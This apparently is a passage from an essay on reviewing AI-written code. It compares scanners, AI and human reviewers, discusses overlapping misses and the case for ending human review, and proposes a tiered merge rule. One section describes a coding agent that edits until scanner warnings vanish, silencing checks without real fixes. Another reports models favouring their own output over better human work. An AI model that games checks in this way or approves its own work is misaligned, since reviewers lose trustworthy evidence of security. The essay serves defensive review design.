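Anthropic is probably an extreme case. A line of generated test data also needs less attention than a line that checks a password. Real backlogs seldom grow like this, because reviewers under pressure read faster or approve changes without reading them. In the example, the team would then merge 1,000 approved but unread lines a day, and it would do better to choose which lines go unread.

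### What scanners and AI reviewers find

The three kinds of reviewer have rather different strengths:

| Reviewer | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Flaws with a fixed pattern, such as MD5 or SQL injection | Missing access checks, and anything else that depends on the application's own rules |
| AI reviewer | Many of the same flaws, and some broken rules that it can infer from neighbouring code | Rules that appear nowhere in the code or the request |
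| Person | Violations of rules that only the business knows | Unfamiliar flaws, and flaws in long changes or when nobody mentions security |

The article *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes an experiment on code that ChatGPT had written for developers in real conversations. The researchers ran several scanners on 2,315 snippets in C, C++ and C#, checked the warnings by hand, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. They then asked three models from 2025 to find and repair these flaws:

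| Model | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 of 56 (82%) | 42 of 56 (75%) |
| GPT-5 | 44 of 56 (79%) | 44 of 56 (79%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 of 56 (80%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |

In a similar test a year earlier, GPT-4o scored only about 50%. The improvement is probably real, but the 80% applies to a narrow group of flaws. The researchers started from scanner warnings, so a scanner could find all 56. We therefore can't tell from this test whether an AI reviewer would find the flaws that scanners miss, and finding those is the main reason to add one.

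In Duarte and colleagues' 2026 tests on access control, one model found 10% of the known flaws on its own and 63% with step-by-step direction, so a single "AI detection rate" means little without the instructions the model was given. There seems to be no good 2026 figure for the most common use, a model reviewing one pull request at a time.

The share of an AI reviewer's warnings that are false depends heavily on how many changes are flawed. Suppose the reviewer flags 80% of flawed changes and 20% of sound ones. If 20 of 100 changes are flawed, it flags 16 of them and 16 sound ones, so half of its warnings are right. If only five are flawed, it flags four of them and 19 sound ones, so about five out of six warnings are wrong, and people soon stop reading the warnings.

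The 20% is only an assumption, but false alarms are common in practice. In the experiment with ChatGPT's code, one file contained only a harmless line that wrote a message to an error log, and the models reported several possible vulnerabilities in it. Nearly half of the flaws that Deng and colleagues' AI auditors reported were wrong or unproven.

The remedy is to ask an AI reviewer for evidence, such as a negative test in which Bob requests Alice's invoice and receives it. A person can run that test in seconds but would need much longer to judge a plausible argument that the invoice function is flawed. Checking the scanner warnings by hand was the main bottleneck in the ChatGPT experiment.

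AI-assisted audits have also found flaws in software that many people had already reviewed. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI found them before attackers did. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) counts this among the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far. It is good evidence that such audits are worth running on important code, but much weaker evidence of their detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the same audits missed.

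Models may also be lenient towards their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. These were mostly research tasks, so the bias may be weaker in a security review, but it is still a reason not to let a model approve its own code.

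### When two checks miss the same flaw

Adding a second check helps only if it finds flaws that the first one misses. Suppose 20 changes each contain a flaw, a human reviewer catches 50% of them, and a scanner catches 40%. The number that gets past both is

$$20\times P(\text{reviewer misses})\times P(\text{scanner misses}\mid\text{reviewer misses})$$

The last factor is the share of the reviewer's misses that the scanner misses as well. If the misses are independent, it is 60%, the same as the scanner's overall miss rate. But it could be anything from 20% to 100%:

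| How the two checks overlap | Extra flaws the scanner finds | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner finds only what the reviewer finds | 0 | 10 |
| Their misses are independent | 4 | 6 |
| The scanner finds only what the reviewer misses | 8 | 2 |

The catch rates are the same in every row, but the number of remaining flaws ranges from two to ten. Without any direction, a reviewer and a scanner probably fall between the first two rows, because both do fairly well on SQL injection and badly on less familiar flaws. If the team tells the reviewer to ignore familiar patterns like SQL injection and check who is allowed to see what, the result should move towards the last row without anyone working harder.

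The same reasoning applies to AI reviewers. Two reviewers that each catch 80% of the 20 flaws would together miss about one if their misses were independent. If they were copies of one model and missed exactly the same flaws, they would miss four, as many as one copy alone. Two runs of one model differ somewhat, so two copies would probably miss slightly fewer than four.

A team can roughly estimate how much its checks overlap by running each one on code from before past vulnerabilities were fixed and recording which flaws it finds. With 20 flaws, the percentages will be very uncertain, but a check that never finds anything the others miss will stand out. The flaws should come from private code if possible, since a model may have memorized public fixes.

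### Editing until the scanner is quiet

Giving a coding agent access to the scanner brings back the habit of stopping when the messages stop. The agent edits, runs the scanner, reads the warnings and edits again until there are none. Suppose the scanner has a rule against MD5:

```python
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()            # warning: weak hash
stored = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()         # no warning
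stored = bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt())    # no warning
```

This scanner does not distinguish between the second and third lines. On the seven-point password scale, however, the second line raises the score only from 1 to 2, because the hash is still fast and unsalted, while the third raises it to 6. The agent may stop at the second line without cheating, since the warning was about MD5 and that line removes it.

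Such edits also make the scanner less useful to the reviewer. In the earlier example, the scanner caught 8 of the 20 flawed changes. If the agent repairs four of them and only silences the warning in the other four, 16 flawed changes remain and the scanner no longer flags any of them. A reviewer who catches half of the 16 leaves eight flaws, compared with six if the agent had repaired all of the scanner's findings. A reviewer who reads less carefully because the report is clean will leave more.

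Teams can still let agents use scanners, since four real repairs are better than none. But once an agent has used a check to guide its edits, passing that check is weaker evidence that the code is secure, so the team needs other checks too.

One remedy is to hide some checks from the code's author. The agent could use one scanner while the merge process runs another, along with a few negative tests the agent has never seen. Liang and colleagues' results support hiding tests, since programs written with the tests in view were more likely to fail the held-back ones. A hidden check soon stops being hidden if the agent receives the full report every time its code fails. It is better to return a general description of the problem and change the details of the test.

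Using a different model for the review, preferably one from another company, should also help. This avoids the most direct form of the bias that Epoch AI found, but the models may still have learned from much of the same public code, so their misses won't be fully independent.

The reviewer should also take a fresh look at the whole change, because each of ten rounds of edits may look like a small improvement even though one of them removed the comparison of accounts. An AI reviewer should therefore start a new session with the written requirement, the original code and the final code, but without the author's conversation or explanation. In the Vendetect case, the reviewer had a detailed and plausible explanation of a repair that left the tool's output empty. A reviewer with only the code and the requirement would have had less reason to believe the repair worked.

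### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents have made routine human review unnecessary. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. In the studies Monperrus cites, reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom find deep bugs. When an agent has written the code, people tend to approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Monperrus proposes having an independent agent review each change and calling in a person only when that agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

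The point about hasty approval is the most convincing, and the evidence above supports it. Only one of the 33 reviewers without a security instruction noticed the logged password, and maintainers decided on many of Codex's requests within minutes. Requiring a person to click "approve" on every change does not ensure that anyone reviews it, and can even do harm if the approval makes others believe that someone did.

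The evidence that agents can take over review is weaker. Monperrus offers no new experiment and relies heavily on SWE-bench, where agents resolve most of the reported bugs. That benchmark measures whether an agent's own fix passes the tests, not whether the agent can find a flaw in someone else's code, and many solutions that pass their tests are insecure. Several of the cited studies of AI review are from 2022 and 2023, so they probably understate what current models can do. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews consistent and deterministic, but recommends running several different agents because a single one may silently approve a bad change.

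The experiments by Braz and colleagues also suggest that human reviewers perform poorly in large part because of how teams ask for reviews. A single instruction raised the share of reviewers who found the logged password from 3% to 46%. A company that has never given this instruction doesn't yet know how well its reviewers can find such flaws.

Some of the practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues collected fear that developers will eventually stop building the understanding that review once demanded. This is opinion, not measurement, but the loss would be serious for security. Someone has to know, for example, who may see an invoice, and a team in which nobody reads the code may gradually lose the people who know this. Monperrus accepts part of this concern and suggests pair programming and mentoring as replacements.

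The two sides are closer than the title suggests. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of flaws it tends to write, and keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. The two sides still disagree about how much code counts as high-risk. Ending compulsory human review seems reasonable for a change to a button's colour, where a rushed approval adds nothing. It seems premature for code that controls who can read what, because a model's results on such flaws ranged from 10% to 63% depending on its instructions.

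### A merge rule

A merge rule states which checks a change must pass before it enters the shared code. The one below depends on what the change touches. Each row adds to the rows above it, and a change that fits several rows follows the lowest of them:

| The change touches | Automatic checks | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Only documentation, wording or styling | Build and existing tests | An AI reviewer, with a person reading a sample |
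| Ordinary code that handles no customer data or outside input | A scanner | An AI reviewer based on a different model from the author's, with a person reading whatever it flags |
| Customer data, outside input, web addresses, libraries, tests, build settings or suppressed warnings | Negative tests, including some that the agent cannot see | One person, with an explicit instruction to look for security problems |
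| Login, permissions, payments, encryption, secret keys or unsafe code | A second scanner that the agent has not used | A second person, who knows this kind of code well |

A few conditions keep the rule from becoming a formality:

- The changed files and lines decide the row. The description does not, because it may leave something out.
- The developer who prompted the agent counts as an author, so someone else has to do the human review.
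- Each warning needs either a repair or a written reason that someone other than the author accepts.
- If a change is too long for the reviewer to read in full, the author splits it.
- After any further edit, all the checks run again on the whole change.

Nobody seems to have tested a rule like this in a trial. Each team will have to adjust the rows. For example, a company that sells maps might move location data to the last row. If the team isn't sure where a file belongs, it should use the stricter row until someone decides.

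The invoice function belongs in the third row because it adds a web address that returns customer data. The original version could have merged under a rule that required only a successful build, the developer's own test and a scan. Here it also has to pass the test in which Bob requests Alice's invoice, and it fails. Without that test, a human reviewer told to look for security problems would still have a fair chance of asking whose invoice it is. When an agent later tidies up the repaired version, the change goes through the same checks because it touches the same file, so they should catch it if the agent removes the comparison of accounts.

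The rule also makes the amount of reading predictable. Suppose 400 of the 3,000 lines the example team writes each day fall in the third row and 200 in the fourth. One person reads the 400 and two people each read the 200, for a total of 800 lines. The team can review 2,000 lines a day, so it can use the remaining 1,200 for samples and flagged changes from the other 2,400.

At 45,000 lines a day with the same proportions, the last two rows alone would require 12,000 lines of reading, or six hours a day for each of the ten engineers. Most teams would not accept that and would have to either have agents write sensitive code more slowly than the rest, or move the access checks into a small shared module that changes rarely, so that most new code never touches them.
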